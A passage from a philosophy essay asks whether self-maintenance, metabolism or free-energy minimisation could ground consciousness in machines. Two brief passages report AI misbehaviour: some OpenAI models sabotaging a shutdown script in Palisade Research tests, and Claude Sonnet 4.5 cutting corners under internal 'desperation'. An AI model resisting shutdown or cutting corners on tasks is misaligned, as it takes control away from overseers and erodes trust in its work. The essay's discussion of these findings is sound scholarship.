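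The network's own choices really do make it work better or worse, which is not true of most homeostatic agents. But it resembles an extremum-seeking controller, which makes small test changes and keeps the ones that help. It is also less exposed to its mistakes than it may seem. In Man and colleagues' pseudocode, the change in learning rate depends on the label the network gives the digit, not on the correct one. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the 3 changes the learning rate as an 8 would. And a bad learning rate doesn't destroy the network, whose connections last as long as someone keeps the file.

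Some programs keep themselves or other programs running. Many servers run a supervisor program that restarts other programs when they crash. A computer worm, such as the one Robert Morris released in 1988, copies itself to other machines, so deleting one copy doesn't get rid of it. Still, a worm doesn't make the memory or processors it uses, and a copy left on a disk for a year doesn't change.

A computer's working memory is a little closer to a cell. Most computers store each bit of it as an electric charge that soon leaks away, so a circuit reads and rewrites every bit, typically every 64 milliseconds. If the power fails, the contents are lost. But the circuit renews only the charges. The transistors, including those in the circuit itself, last for years without renewal, whereas a bacterium also replaces the enzymes that make its replacement parts.

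### Mortal computation

Engineers design computers so that programs can outlast the machines they run on. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) argue for giving up this ability. They call ordinary software "immortal" because anyone can run a copy of it on new hardware. In mortal computation, the program is inseparable from its hardware, so what the system has learned is lost when the hardware fails.

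A network of analog components shows how this could work. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store a connection's strength and multiply a signal by it in the same place. No two memristors are exactly alike. One might turn a setting of 0.9 into a strength of 0.99, while its counterpart on another chip turns the same setting into 0.81. A network that learned on the first chip would have adjusted to that chip's memristors, so its settings would give the wrong results on the second.

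Ororbia and Friston's most practical argument is that hardware can avoid much of the energy used to move numbers by computing where it stores them. In conventional computers, moving a number between a separate memory chip and the processor takes nearly 100 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Ororbia and Friston also claim, more broadly, that intelligent behaviour is inseparable from persisting in an environment that could end one's existence, and they connect mortal computation with autopoiesis.

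A chip can be mortal without regulating itself, however. It could lie in a drawer for ten years and do nothing to preserve itself. An old thermostat with a metal strip is mortal in much the same sense, because its response to temperature depends on that particular strip. So mortality by itself doesn't answer the thermostat objection, but it does remove one reason to doubt that machines have anything to lose, which is that someone could always restore them from a copy.

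### Where language models stand

Present language models are a clear example of immortal computation. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that its developer can run on thousands of machines at once. Answering a question normally leaves the weights unchanged. The model keeps a temporary record of the conversation, but it maintains nothing that would break down when the conversation ends. People and other machines supply electricity to its hardware, remove the heat and replace broken chips.

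Models can still behave as if they had something to lose. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, some of OpenAI's models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. Like the recharging robot, these models acted to avoid a limit but do not make any of their own parts. Shutting down a model also destroys much less than killing an animal, because someone can run the same weights again later.

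Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, imagine an AI that begs for its continued existence, and argue that it is permissible to unplug it. They note that AI systems need energy and must get rid of waste like any other physical system, but consider them "at best a functional mimic" because they are not autopoietic (self-producing). Their argument depends on a form of idealism in which experience is fundamental and a living body is how a conscious subject appears from outside. Someone who rejects idealism can still agree that present models don't meet the biological criterion. But at least this reason for denying that a machine has experience would not apply to one that did produce itself.

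Others would change the criterion. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, build on a theory by David Krakauer and colleagues that defines an individual by how it carries information from its past into its future, rather than by its membrane or chemistry. Software might then be a self-maintaining individual without making any physical parts. Silicon systems could meet this criterion more easily, but it brings back the thermostat objection, since a cruise control's integral term also carries information from past to future. Dror and colleagues anticipate this, arguing that depending on one's history is not enough and that a system must also maintain a distinction between itself and its environment. Whether a cruise control qualifies depends on how much is required to maintain that distinction.

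### Robots that grow

In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could register strain and damage anywhere in its body. They hoped that a process resembling homeostasis would give such robots something like feelings, which the robots could use to evaluate their own actions. They did not report a working machine. A rubber glove can also be damaged, but the robot would detect the damage and act on it, which might make it adaptive, though it would still not be making its own sensors.

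Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built robots that add to their own bodies. The robots are made of Truss Links, motorised bars that extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and have magnets at their ends. A single bar can only crawl forward and backward. In the main experiment, three bars joined into a triangle and three more into a star, and the triangle then added the star to itself. The combined shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a pyramid with a triangular base. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

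With the stick, the robot moved 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. Each step covered less ground, 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27, but took 16 seconds instead of 36. In other demonstrations, a robot dropped a dead bar and replaced it with one it found, and one robot helped another form a pyramid.

Wyder and colleagues say that a robot has a metabolism if it grows without help from any machine other than robots made of the same components, and takes in only energy and ready-made robots or robot parts. Their robots depend on people in ways this definition allows. An operator used a keyboard to choose the movements or start prewritten scripts. Each of the bars the robots are built from came with its own motors and charged batteries, and no robot made any of the bars.

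An animal also takes in some parts ready-made. People can't make nine of the twenty amino acids in their proteins, and Wyder and colleagues compare their bars to amino acids. But an animal assembles amino acids into enzymes, and some of these enzymes do the assembling. The robot's bars don't change after they leave the workshop, and the assembly doesn't produce the operator who directs it. The bars would also stay intact if the operator did nothing.

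Living material doesn't make up for this by itself. Bishop and Nasuto describe a robot, which Nasuto helped to build, whose controller was a culture of rat neurons on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its wheels. The system showed no sign of agency or understanding of its own, and Bishop and Nasuto conclude that neurons don't supply meaning when engineers use them as components. They call this arrangement weak embodiment, as opposed to strong embodiment, in which a system's own activity would produce its materials, structure and controls. The experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion, because nobody had a test that could detect minimal agency in a dish of neurons. But it does illustrate that a machine can fail the criterion even when each of the cells controlling it meets it.

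Chemists have come closer to self-production. Tibor Gánti described a minimal cell, the chemoton, with three linked reaction systems that supply materials, copy a template and make the membrane. In the early 1990s Pier Luigi Luisi's group made tiny clusters of soap-like molecules that speed up the reaction producing more of the same molecules, so the clusters multiply. But these clusters do nothing to avoid running out of material, so they lack adaptivity, and they are made of carbon compounds.

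The closest silicon equivalent is still only a plan. A 1980 NASA study outlined a factory on the Moon that would mine soil, refine it and make most of its own parts. Chips would probably be among the hardest parts to make, because a modern chip factory is one of the most complicated things people build.

### Rosen's proof

These failures show that no silicon system has met the criterion. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made the stronger claim that no machine could meet it. He distinguished a reaction's materials from its efficient cause, which is what makes the reaction happen. In a cell, sugar is a material and an enzyme is an efficient cause. A system is closed to efficient causation if it makes all its own efficient causes.

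Rosen noticed a threat of infinite regress. Let f stand for a cell's metabolism, which turns food into products. The enzymes that perform f wear out, so the cell needs a repair system, Φ, which makes new f from the products. But Φ wears out too, so something must make new Φ, and adding another repair system only repeats the problem.

His solution was that f and the products might be enough to settle what Φ is. Take some product b, from which Φ makes f, so that

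Φ(b) = f

If no two possible repair systems would make the same f from b, then only one Φ is compatible with f and b. For example, if the only possibilities are Φ₁, which makes f₁ from b, and Φ₂, which makes f₂, then a cell that contains b and f₁ must have Φ₁. Nothing from outside is needed to specify the repair system, so the loop closes. But this doesn't explain how the repair system is made, and biologists have to find the chemical process that makes it.

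Rosen argued that no mechanism can contain such a loop and that computers can't fully simulate organisms. His student Aloisius Louie developed the proofs further, and Bishop and Nasuto use them to argue against the view that a complicated enough machine would be alive. On their account, Louie proved that closure is all or nothing, so adding components to a machine can never produce it. They compare trying to produce it this way to trying to reach the Moon by stacking bricks.

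Closure being all or nothing doesn't mean that engineers can't achieve it. A ring road is either complete or not, and a crew can complete it by adding the last hundred metres. To show that engineers can't close the loop, one would have to show that something prevents the last step.

A strict all-or-nothing reading also seems to exclude people. Several B vitamins are parts of working enzymes, and we have to eat them because our cells can't make them. A defender can classify vitamins as materials rather than parts, but could then classify some of a machine's bought-in components the same way.

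The mathematics is in dispute too. In 2006 the computer scientist Dominique Chu and the mathematician Weng Kin Ho reviewed Rosen's central proof, which they said nobody had properly evaluated. They found some of his main notions ill defined and concluded that the proof was wrong. Louie replied that they had misdefined "mechanism", which made their assessment worthless. In a later article, Chu and Ho argued that the proof rests on assumptions Rosen hadn't justified, including the assumption that, for mechanisms, a model made by analysing the whole system is always equivalent to one built up from its parts.

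In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed closure to efficient causation in the lambda calculus, a notation that underlies many programming languages. They concluded that nothing in principle prevents simulating it, though they allowed that closure may not capture everything about life. Bishop and Nasuto treat Rosen's result as settled mathematics, but this exchange gives little reason to do so.

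Even if the theorem holds, its effect depends on what "mechanism" means. Bishop and Nasuto describe a mechanism as a system whose organisation comes from outside. A factory that came to make and maintain all its own machinery would stop being a mechanism in that sense, whoever had built it. This may be how they can accept Rosen's theorem while allowing that a non-biological system could in principle be conscious.

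### Simulated storms and real pumps

Searle offered a simpler reason why running a program can't be enough. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone wet. In 2026, Alexander Lerchner used the term "abstraction fallacy" for the mistake of treating an abstract description as the physical process it describes. Bishop and Nasuto hold that a system instantiates a process only if it physically is that process.

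A simulated cell does not produce itself, because it makes no physical parts. A simulated bacterium takes in no sugar and makes no enzymes, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. But a simulated calculator really adds, and a program that simulates a metal strip, connected to a thermometer and a boiler, really regulates a room's temperature. Regulation, like addition, can be done by a simulation, which is partly why it is so easy to give to machines.

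A functionalist might say that a simulated organism has a simulated stake in its simulated survival, and that this is all a mind needs. This position is coherent, but it drops the criterion of self-production, since the agent no longer has to make anything that physically exists.

Lerchner also argues that a program with a robot body would be as cut off from the world as one without sensors. The robot's sensors convert light or heat into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, and the program handles only the numbers. Bishop and Nasuto support this with the example of an electronic gate that puts out 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes "or", so which computation it performs depends on how an observer reads the voltages.

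The gate's effects on other things, however, don't depend on how anyone interprets it. If it controls a coolant pump, the pump runs only when both inputs are at 5 volts, whatever labels people give those voltages. Bacteria use similar logic: *Escherichia coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose mainly when lactose is present and glucose, which it prefers, is not. The cell's control molecules carry out an "and" and a "not" while physically responding to the sugar. So if a machine made its own parts under the control of a chip, the difference between simulation and reality would not count against it, because the parts would be real.

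### A functionalist case for metabolism

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith argues that someone who cares about metabolism can still be a functionalist. Searle took biology to matter because of the causal powers of brains, and many functionalists concluded that caring about metabolism meant rejecting functionalism. Godfrey-Smith replies that a system's functional organisation has both coarse and fine features. He accepts that a robot may really perceive, learn and decide, as a dog does. But the two do these things in very different ways, and those fine-grained differences are functional as well as material.

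Many of these differences come from the scale at which metabolism works. Inside a cell, parts a few millionths of a millimetre across move about in water, and water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell works by biasing this random motion towards useful results. Godfrey-Smith thinks that life could hardly have begun at the scale of ordinary machines, where nothing moves spontaneously like this. Living systems also change slightly with use, and a neuron that receives the same stimulus several times doesn't respond identically each time. Engineers design computers to change as little as possible with use, unless a program requires it.

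Chalmers imagines a surgeon replacing someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. Since the person's behaviour stays the same throughout, Chalmers finds it very implausible that their experience could fade away or suddenly vanish. Godfrey-Smith replies that the behaviour would not stay the same, because the chips could match the neurons only roughly. The timing and variation of the person's behaviour would change along with what went on inside them.

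It is hard to say which fine features matter. An engineer could add random variation to a chip, or program it to change with use, and no one has shown that trillions of molecular collisions contribute anything to experience that a good approximation would miss. Godfrey-Smith concludes only that there is no reason to think the usual kind of AI system could have experience relevantly like ours, and leaves open whether it could have some other kind. He says that no particular molecules need be essential and that artificially produced living activity would count, though he expects it to come from a different path than ordinary AI and robotics.

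### Whether such a machine would be alive

There is strong evidence that no present silicon system meets the criterion, but only weak evidence that none could, because Rosen's proof is contested and the argument from simulation applies only to systems that simulate.

A chip alone is still a poor candidate, because it depends on its billions of transistors staying where the factory put them. A chip that had to rebuild them every few days would be a different kind of device. A larger machine that made its own chips and the tools for making them would be a better candidate. Its parts might last far longer than most of a cell's proteins, but that can't disqualify it, since some proteins in the lens of the human eye are as old as the person.

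Maturana and Varela define life by its organisation, not its materials, so by their definition a machine like this would be alive if it also made its own boundary. Godfrey-Smith thinks "life" covers a cluster of features, with metabolism on one side and reproduction and evolution on the other, and sees no point in asking which is essential. A machine that maintained itself but never reproduced would have only one side of the cluster. The same is true of most mules, which are sterile, although they descend from animals that reproduced.

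If the machine is alive, Seth's view that only living things can be conscious does not exclude it. If it isn't, a defender of that view must say what it lacks. Carbon is one possible answer, but it raises the same difficulty as proteins and ions. Another is evolutionary descent, but requiring that would also exclude Swampman, the accidental copy of a living person.

As with the bacterium, the objection would be weaker if applied to a machine that had to keep finding materials to rebuild itself, because few people would be sure that such a machine had no mind.

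## From self-regulation to felt experience

Even if some form of regulation, such as an organism's constant remaking of its own parts, separates every living thing from every thermostat, that difference would not by itself explain why a system that keeps itself going should feel anything. Antonio Damasio, Mark Solms and Anil Seth each start from bodily regulation and add something to it.

### Damasio on nerves and flesh

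In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, Damasio and Damasio (2024) distinguish sensing from feeling. When chemicals touch a bacterium's membrane, molecules there detect them and the cell responds. The response is intelligent, but the cell can't represent its own situation, so it doesn't know that it has sensed anything. An animal with a nervous system can map the state of its own body. Damasio and Damasio call hunger, thirst, pain and well-being homeostatic feelings, and regard them as the first form of consciousness. Sight and hearing then add a view of the surroundings from the standpoint of the body that feels.

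In their view, a nervous system alone would not produce feelings. They note that most nerve fibres from the inner organs lack myelin, the insulating sheath around fast fibres such as those that serve vision. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) describes the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs and gut. About 80% of its fibres carry signals toward the brain, and about 80% have no myelin. They lie so close together that chemicals from the surrounding tissue can alter their signals. A few brain regions also lack the barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. One of them detects toxins and can trigger vomiting.

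Singer and Damasio conclude that the body and nervous system blend into each other, and that the resulting graded, continuous signals are the basis of feeling. They admit that few studies have identified the molecules involved. The step from this anatomy to feeling is harder to support than the anatomy itself. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends continuously, in direct contact with the air it measures, so graded contact with the regulated quantity can't be enough for feeling.

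They also argue that homeostatic feelings have to be conscious, because an animal could not guide its behaviour by a feeling it didn't know about. But on Damasio's own account, bacteria steer toward food without knowing anything, so some signals guide behaviour without being felt. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux describes much the same loops between organs and brain as Damasio, but gives feelings no role in them, according to a review of his book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*.

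Damasio holds that homeostasis is both necessary for feeling and part of what feeling consists in. The thermostat is not a counterexample to either claim, but he still has to explain why the mingling of nerves with body tissue should feel like something.

### Solms on competing needs

In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms (2019) writes, "I do not believe that thermostats are conscious." He doesn't think all living things are conscious either. He notes that even in people, much regulation, such as the control of blood pressure, happens without feeling.

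Solms thinks feeling begins when automatic responses can't meet a need. When a body is slightly short of water, the kidneys save some. When that isn't enough, the animal has to go and drink, and it feels thirsty. But it can't drink, eat and sleep at the same time, and sleep doesn't make up for a lack of water. So the brain has to keep the needs apart and rank them, and the ranking changes with circumstances. Inherited responses and habits can deal with familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, according to Solms, feelings guide the animal. Moving away from a set point feels bad, and moving back toward it feels good. He calls consciousness "felt uncertainty".

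Solms's main evidence comes from the brainstem. Children born with almost no cerebral cortex still smile, laugh, fuss and prefer some toys to others, whereas a small injury in the upper brainstem can cause a coma. The upper brainstem also helps regulate the body. Other neuroscientists, including Christof Koch, think it merely enables consciousness, as a power cord enables a radio to play. Solms replies that electrical stimulation of the upper brainstem and connected regions produces strong emotions, which patients describe. This is good evidence that these regions affect what people feel, but weaker evidence that they could produce feeling alone, because these patients have a cortex.

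A system may be able to rank its needs without feeling them. Suppose a controller can run a museum's heater or its dehumidifier, but not both. The air is 3 degrees too cold and 12 percentage points too humid. If the controller gives each degree a weight of 5 and each point of humidity a weight of 1, the cold scores 15 and the humidity 12, so it runs the heater. When a fragile painting arrives, the staff double the weight on humidity, which now scores 24, so the controller runs the dehumidifier instead. It ranks different kinds of needs according to the circumstances, but nobody thinks it feels them.

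Solms could answer that the staff chose the weights, whereas an animal has to cope with situations nobody foresaw. But he grants that unconscious "feelings" could conceivably do the same job. He compares feeling to walking on legs, which is one way to get around and happens to be the way vertebrates do it. This reasonably explains why feeling might have evolved, but it leaves open why this way of ranking needs should be felt.

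On this view, ordinary homeostasis is part of the basis of feeling but is not sufficient for it. Solms seems to treat an extended form, in which a system ranks several needs under uncertainty, as what feeling is when described from outside. The thermostat lacks the extended form, but a machine could have it. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes a software agent that must balance three needs to "survive" in a virtual world, and argues that it has distressing feelings when it is failing. The paper concedes that the agent is in many ways like others that learn to play computer games. A defender who requires a system to make its own physical parts would reject the argument, as would anyone who thinks that adding a third appliance and unfamiliar weather would not be enough to give the museum controller feelings.

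### Seth on predicting the body

Seth starts from a theory of perception called predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and uses the errors to correct its predictions. Suppose the brain expects a body temperature of 37 degrees and signals from the nerves indicate 38. If it treats both as equally reliable, it settles on 37.5. If it treats the signals as three times as reliable as its prediction, it settles on 37.75. It can instead act to make its prediction come true, for example by making the body sweat.

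Chandaria, Seth and colleagues summarise Seth's "beast machine" theory. The brain predicts the state of the body to control it, and these inner perceptions are what people call feelings. Whether a feeling is pleasant depends on how well the body is doing in the circumstances. Seth thinks that perception of the outside world and the sense of being a self grow out of this control of the body.

Fever fits the idea well. A person whose body is at 38 degrees and heading for 39 feels cold and wants blankets, although they are warmer than usual. The feeling depends on the gap between their present temperature and the one their body is defending. But a thermostat set to 39 would also switch on the heating at 38. The gap helps explain why the person feels cold instead of hot, but not why they feel anything.

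Seth sees control of the body as part of the basis of experience, and he holds that life is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The thermostat is not a counterexample to his view either, since it isn't alive. It is still unclear how much of his explanation depends on life and how much on prediction.

### What free energy measures

Solms and Seth both draw on the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Roughly, it states that anything that persists as a distinct system can be described as reducing a quantity called free energy, which measures how badly the system's predictions fit its sensory signals. For a single signal, the formula that Solms gives becomes

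F = ½(ωe² − ln ω)

Here e is the prediction error, ω is the "precision" (how reliable the error signal is), and ln is the natural logarithm. A system can lower F by acting, changing its prediction or changing ω.

A room heater with an integral controller also lowers F. Let T be the room's temperature, treat the set point of 20 degrees as the prediction, and let e = T − 20. The heater adds u degrees to the outside temperature. If the controller changes u in whatever direction lowers F, at a rate equal to the slope, then

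du/dt = −∂F/∂u = ω(20 − T)

This is the equation for integral control, with ω in place of 1/τ. When the room is at 15 degrees and ω is 1, F is 12.5, and it falls to zero as the room returns to 20. Solms himself says that these dynamics do not distinguish conscious from unconscious processes.

He adds that ω must change too. Lowering F with respect to ω gives

dω/dt = ½(1/ω − e²)

If errors are usually about 2 degrees, ω settles at ¼, and if they are usually about half a degree, it settles at 4. The system therefore relies less on a signal whose errors are usually large. Solms identifies affect, the feeling of better or worse, with the adjustment of ω. But some navigation systems also estimate how noisy their sensors are and adjust how much they rely on them. Solms allows that a machine or an organism could set its precision automatically and feel nothing. So his account of feeling depends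 on competing needs and unfamiliar situations, which a formula for a single signal doesn't include.

### A steam governor with beliefs

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, applied the formalism to James Watt's governor, whose spinning weights open and close an engine's steam valve. They described it as an agent that observes ψ, the angle of its own arms, and has a model of the hidden state x that produces this angle:

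ψ = x + noise

dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + noise

In the first line, the observed angle reflects the hidden state with some error. In the second, the hidden state returns to ψ₀ at a speed set by α. Baltieri and colleagues then worked out how such an agent would reduce its free energy.

They made two main assumptions to simplify the result. They took α to be very large, so the agent's estimate of x goes straight to ψ₀ and stays there, whatever the arms are doing. The agent then never changes its mind about the angle and can reduce its error only by acting. They also set the precision of its observations to k/I, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the arms' position to the engine's torque. With a suitable choice for the effect of actions on the angle, the agent's action a follows

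da/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀)

This is the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium. The governor can therefore be described mathematically as perceiving, predicting and acting. But the match depends on constants that Baltieri and colleagues took from the mechanics of the engine.

The supposed goal, the arm angle ψ₀, also comes from the mechanics. In the equations, the cosine of ψ₀ equals the load on the engine divided by k. If the load is half of k, the arms settle at 60 degrees, and with arms half a metre long, the spindle turns about once a second. If the load rises to 0.8 of k, the arms settle at about 37 degrees and the spindle slows to about 0.79 turns a second. ψ₀ is just the angle at which the forces balance, though the formalism treats it as the governor's expectation.

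Baltieri and colleagues add that one could equally well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They conclude that the predictive model belongs to the scientist who describes the governor, and that looking for it inside the governor is a category mistake. Coulomb's law similarly contains the distance between two electrons, but nobody supposes that one electron calculates that distance before repelling the other. Baltieri and colleagues also accept that virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error.

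If the kind of regulation that is supposed to matter (K) is free-energy minimisation, then premise 2 of the thermostat objection is true of thermostats and of almost everything else. This doesn't refute Solms or Seth, since neither claims that free-energy minimisation is sufficient for experience. But it means that a successful free-energy description of the brain is no evidence that the brain's regulation produces feeling.

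Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, answer that being a model differs from having one. To an outside observer, the governor *is* a model of its engine because its arms reflect the engine's speed, whereas a brain *has* a model that it uses to make predictions. They suggest that having a model may matter for imagination, voluntary action and perhaps the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. The distinction is a matter of degree. Scientists have evidence that a system has a model when this assumption leads them to predictions they would not otherwise have made. If a rat has a map of a maze, for example, it should take a sensible detour when its usual path is blocked.

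The distinction between being a model and having one separates brains from governors, but not from all controllers. Many oil refineries use model predictive control, in which a computer stores a model of the process, tries out possible valve settings in the model, including ones it never uses, and applies the best one. Seth can still exclude such a controller because it isn't alive, but that reason doesn't depend on the distinction.

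### Bacteria, plants and neurons in a dish

The objector can also replace the thermostat with a bacterium or a dandelion, since both, like animals, have to keep making their own working parts. Damasio, Solms and Seth can all answer that such regulation isn't sufficient for experience, but the further conditions they propose must then explain why animals feel and dandelions don't.

Other theorists accept that all life has some minimal feeling. Arthur Reber puts this most plainly, claiming that every cell is sentient. Damasio and Damasio reject his claim because they see nothing in his account of a cell that could produce the representations they think feeling requires. Experiments on bacteria are unlikely to settle the disagreement, since both sides already agree that bacteria sense and respond intelligently. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*,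 point out that on some accounts, bacteria count as cognitive because they adjust their activity to their surroundings. Someone could accept this without thinking that bacteria feel anything.

Chandaria and colleagues describe the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal for a physical basis of feeling in single cells. Cells keep a voltage of about 150 millivolts across a membrane 5 nanometres thick, or 30 million volts per metre. When a cell runs short of food or oxygen, the voltage changes, which alters the shapes of thousands of proteins. One signal therefore reflects the condition of the whole cell and affects many of its parts at once. This would help explain why a cell might have a single state of doing well or badly. It is less clear why that state should be felt, since the voltage of a torch battery also falls as the battery runs down, and this affects everything connected to it.

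Bekkers and Ciaunica distinguish two senses of experience. In the usual sense, experience is what something is like for someone, and it disappears under anaesthesia. In their more basic sense, it is the process of living through events, which every living thing does. A patient who loses a toe under anaesthetic undergoes the loss without feeling it. Bekkers and Ciaunica compare the basic kind to a pool and the felt kind to waves on its surface.

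It is easy to accept that bacteria have experience in the basic sense, because this adds little to saying that they are alive. But the thermostat objection is about experience in the usual sense. Bekkers and Ciaunica also describe the pool as a "feeling of *being*" that continues in dreamless sleep, which implies experience in the usual sense. They also say that anaesthesia removes feeling, which could not be true if an anaesthetised patient felt something all along.

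Neurons in a culture dish are a further problem, because they can restore their firing rates after a day-long disturbance. If firing-rate homeostasis were sufficient for experience, such a dish would have experiences. The makers of DishBrain connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of *Pong*, giving them predictable stimulation when they hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when they missed. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of such systems, considers whether DishBrain could be conscious under the free-energy theory that its makers accept, to avoid imposing a different one. This is fair to the makers, but the theory also describes a steam governor, so it can't settle the question on its own.

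Damasio could say that the neurons in the dish have no organs to mingle with, and Solms that they don't have to choose between needs, since an incubator and a technician supply their warmth and food. Each answer seems right under its own theory. But in giving these answers, Damasio and Solms would also concede that living neurons can regulate themselves without thereby producing feeling.

### A cell's set point and an animal's feeling

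Even in a living brain, each neuron has its own firing-rate set point, whereas experience seems to belong to the whole animal. If one neuron in someone's visual cortex fires at 8 Hz instead of its set point of 5 Hz, the person doesn't feel the difference. And the rats' neurons lowered their firing rates mainly during sleep, when animals presumably experience less than they do awake.

The three theories avoid this difficulty because they concern the regulation of the whole body, including its temperature and water, rather than the neuron's own loop. Solms describes the nervous system as regulating the body on behalf of the whole organism, and even treats the other organs as external to the nervous system. Firing-rate homeostasis may keep the necessary circuits working, as the blood supply does, without being part of what makes a feeling. A defender who chose it because it is more sophisticated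 than a thermostat would be relying on the wrong kind of regulation.

Anyone who thinks that each cell has its own feelings must explain how the feelings of some 86 billion neurons make up one person's experience. In William James's classic version of this problem, twelve people each think of one word of a sentence, but none of them thinks the whole sentence. The cells of a brain are much more closely connected than the twelve people, but nobody has explained how connecting small experiences makes a larger one.

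Even when we consider the whole body, feeling does not follow from what is at stake. A person who breathes pure nitrogen may feel little distress before losing consciousness, because the urge to breathe depends mostly on carbon dioxide, which the person can still exhale. High blood pressure can damage the heart for years without any feeling. Someone with a fever, by contrast, may feel dreadful while the fever helps them recover. Damasio, Solms and Seth can explain some of this, since nerves and brains respond to the signals they receive rather than to danger itself. But these cases count against the simpler claim that a threat to an organism's existence is enough by itself to produce a feeling.

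### Scoring a thermostat

Chandaria and colleagues' model treats regulation as one piece of evidence among many. Its 37 indicators fall into five levels: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. At each level, the model estimates the probability that a system has the organisation that theories at that level require. It then averages the five probabilities, weighting each by how much confidence someone has in that kind of theory. The default weights are equal.

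They granted the thermostat two indicators, some kind of homeostatic regulation and responses that suit the size of a change. Its score stayed at 0.000 when they put 80% of the weight on the two most abstract levels or on the two most concerned with bodies. A fly, which they credited with all six indicators at the level of the organism, scored 0.913 with equal weights.

Some invented numbers show how one kind of regulation can count for so little. Suppose that having an indicator multiplies the odds of the required organisation by four, and that lacking one divides them by four. The thermostat has one organismic indicator and lacks five, so the evidence at this level is 256 to 1 against. Starting from even odds, the probability that it has the required organisation falls to about 0.4%, before accounting for its failures at other levels. So someone can treat homeostasis as evidence of consciousness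 without having to conclude that thermostats are probably conscious.

The 0.000 also depends on which indicators the model includes. No level represents Chalmers's view that experience may accompany any states whose differences have effects, a condition a thermostat fully meets. Chandaria and colleagues also say they made up the indicator patterns in their examples for illustration.

The model treats the indicators at each level as independent, given the organisation they are evidence for. But a system that doesn't sense its own condition will probably also lack feelings about that condition, so the model may count one shortcoming more than once. One indicator, valenced affect, also requires "a felt quality of better or worse". Anyone who credits a fly with this indicator has already decided that the fly feels something, so the fly's high score partly reflects that decision.

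### The functionalist answer

A computational functionalist can accept nearly everything that Damasio, Solms and Seth say about human feelings but deny that it applies to experience in general. Chandaria and colleagues respond that homeostatic regulation may be a feature of our consciousness and not of consciousness as such. Our brains evolved to keep bodies alive, so our experience is full of hunger, pain and tiredness. A system that never had a body to look after might lack these feelings and still have other kinds of experience.

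Organismic functionalists reply that experience is a matter of caring, so a system with nothing at stake has no experiences. A few people with brain damage say they feel pain but don't mind it, which counts against this view. However, they still care about other things, so their cases show only that a particular experience can stop mattering to someone who has it.

Chandaria and colleagues discuss a case in which something like caring appears without a body. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as calm and desperation and affect its behaviour. More "desperation" makes the model more likely to cut corners, but failing a coding test doesn't threaten its existence. A computational functionalist may take these patterns as some evidence of experience, while an organismic functionalist will say they lack what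 makes an emotion felt. More facts about the model's behaviour would not resolve this disagreement.

Human evidence doesn't settle the question either. In intensive care, a patient may be awake while a ventilator breathes for them, a dialysis machine cleans their blood and a heated blanket keeps them warm. So a person can have experiences without doing all of their own regulating. But the patient's brainstem still monitors the body and their cells still maintain themselves, and if all of this stopped, the patient would die. We therefore can't tell from such patients whether regulation is necessary for experience itself or only for keeping alive the brain that has it.
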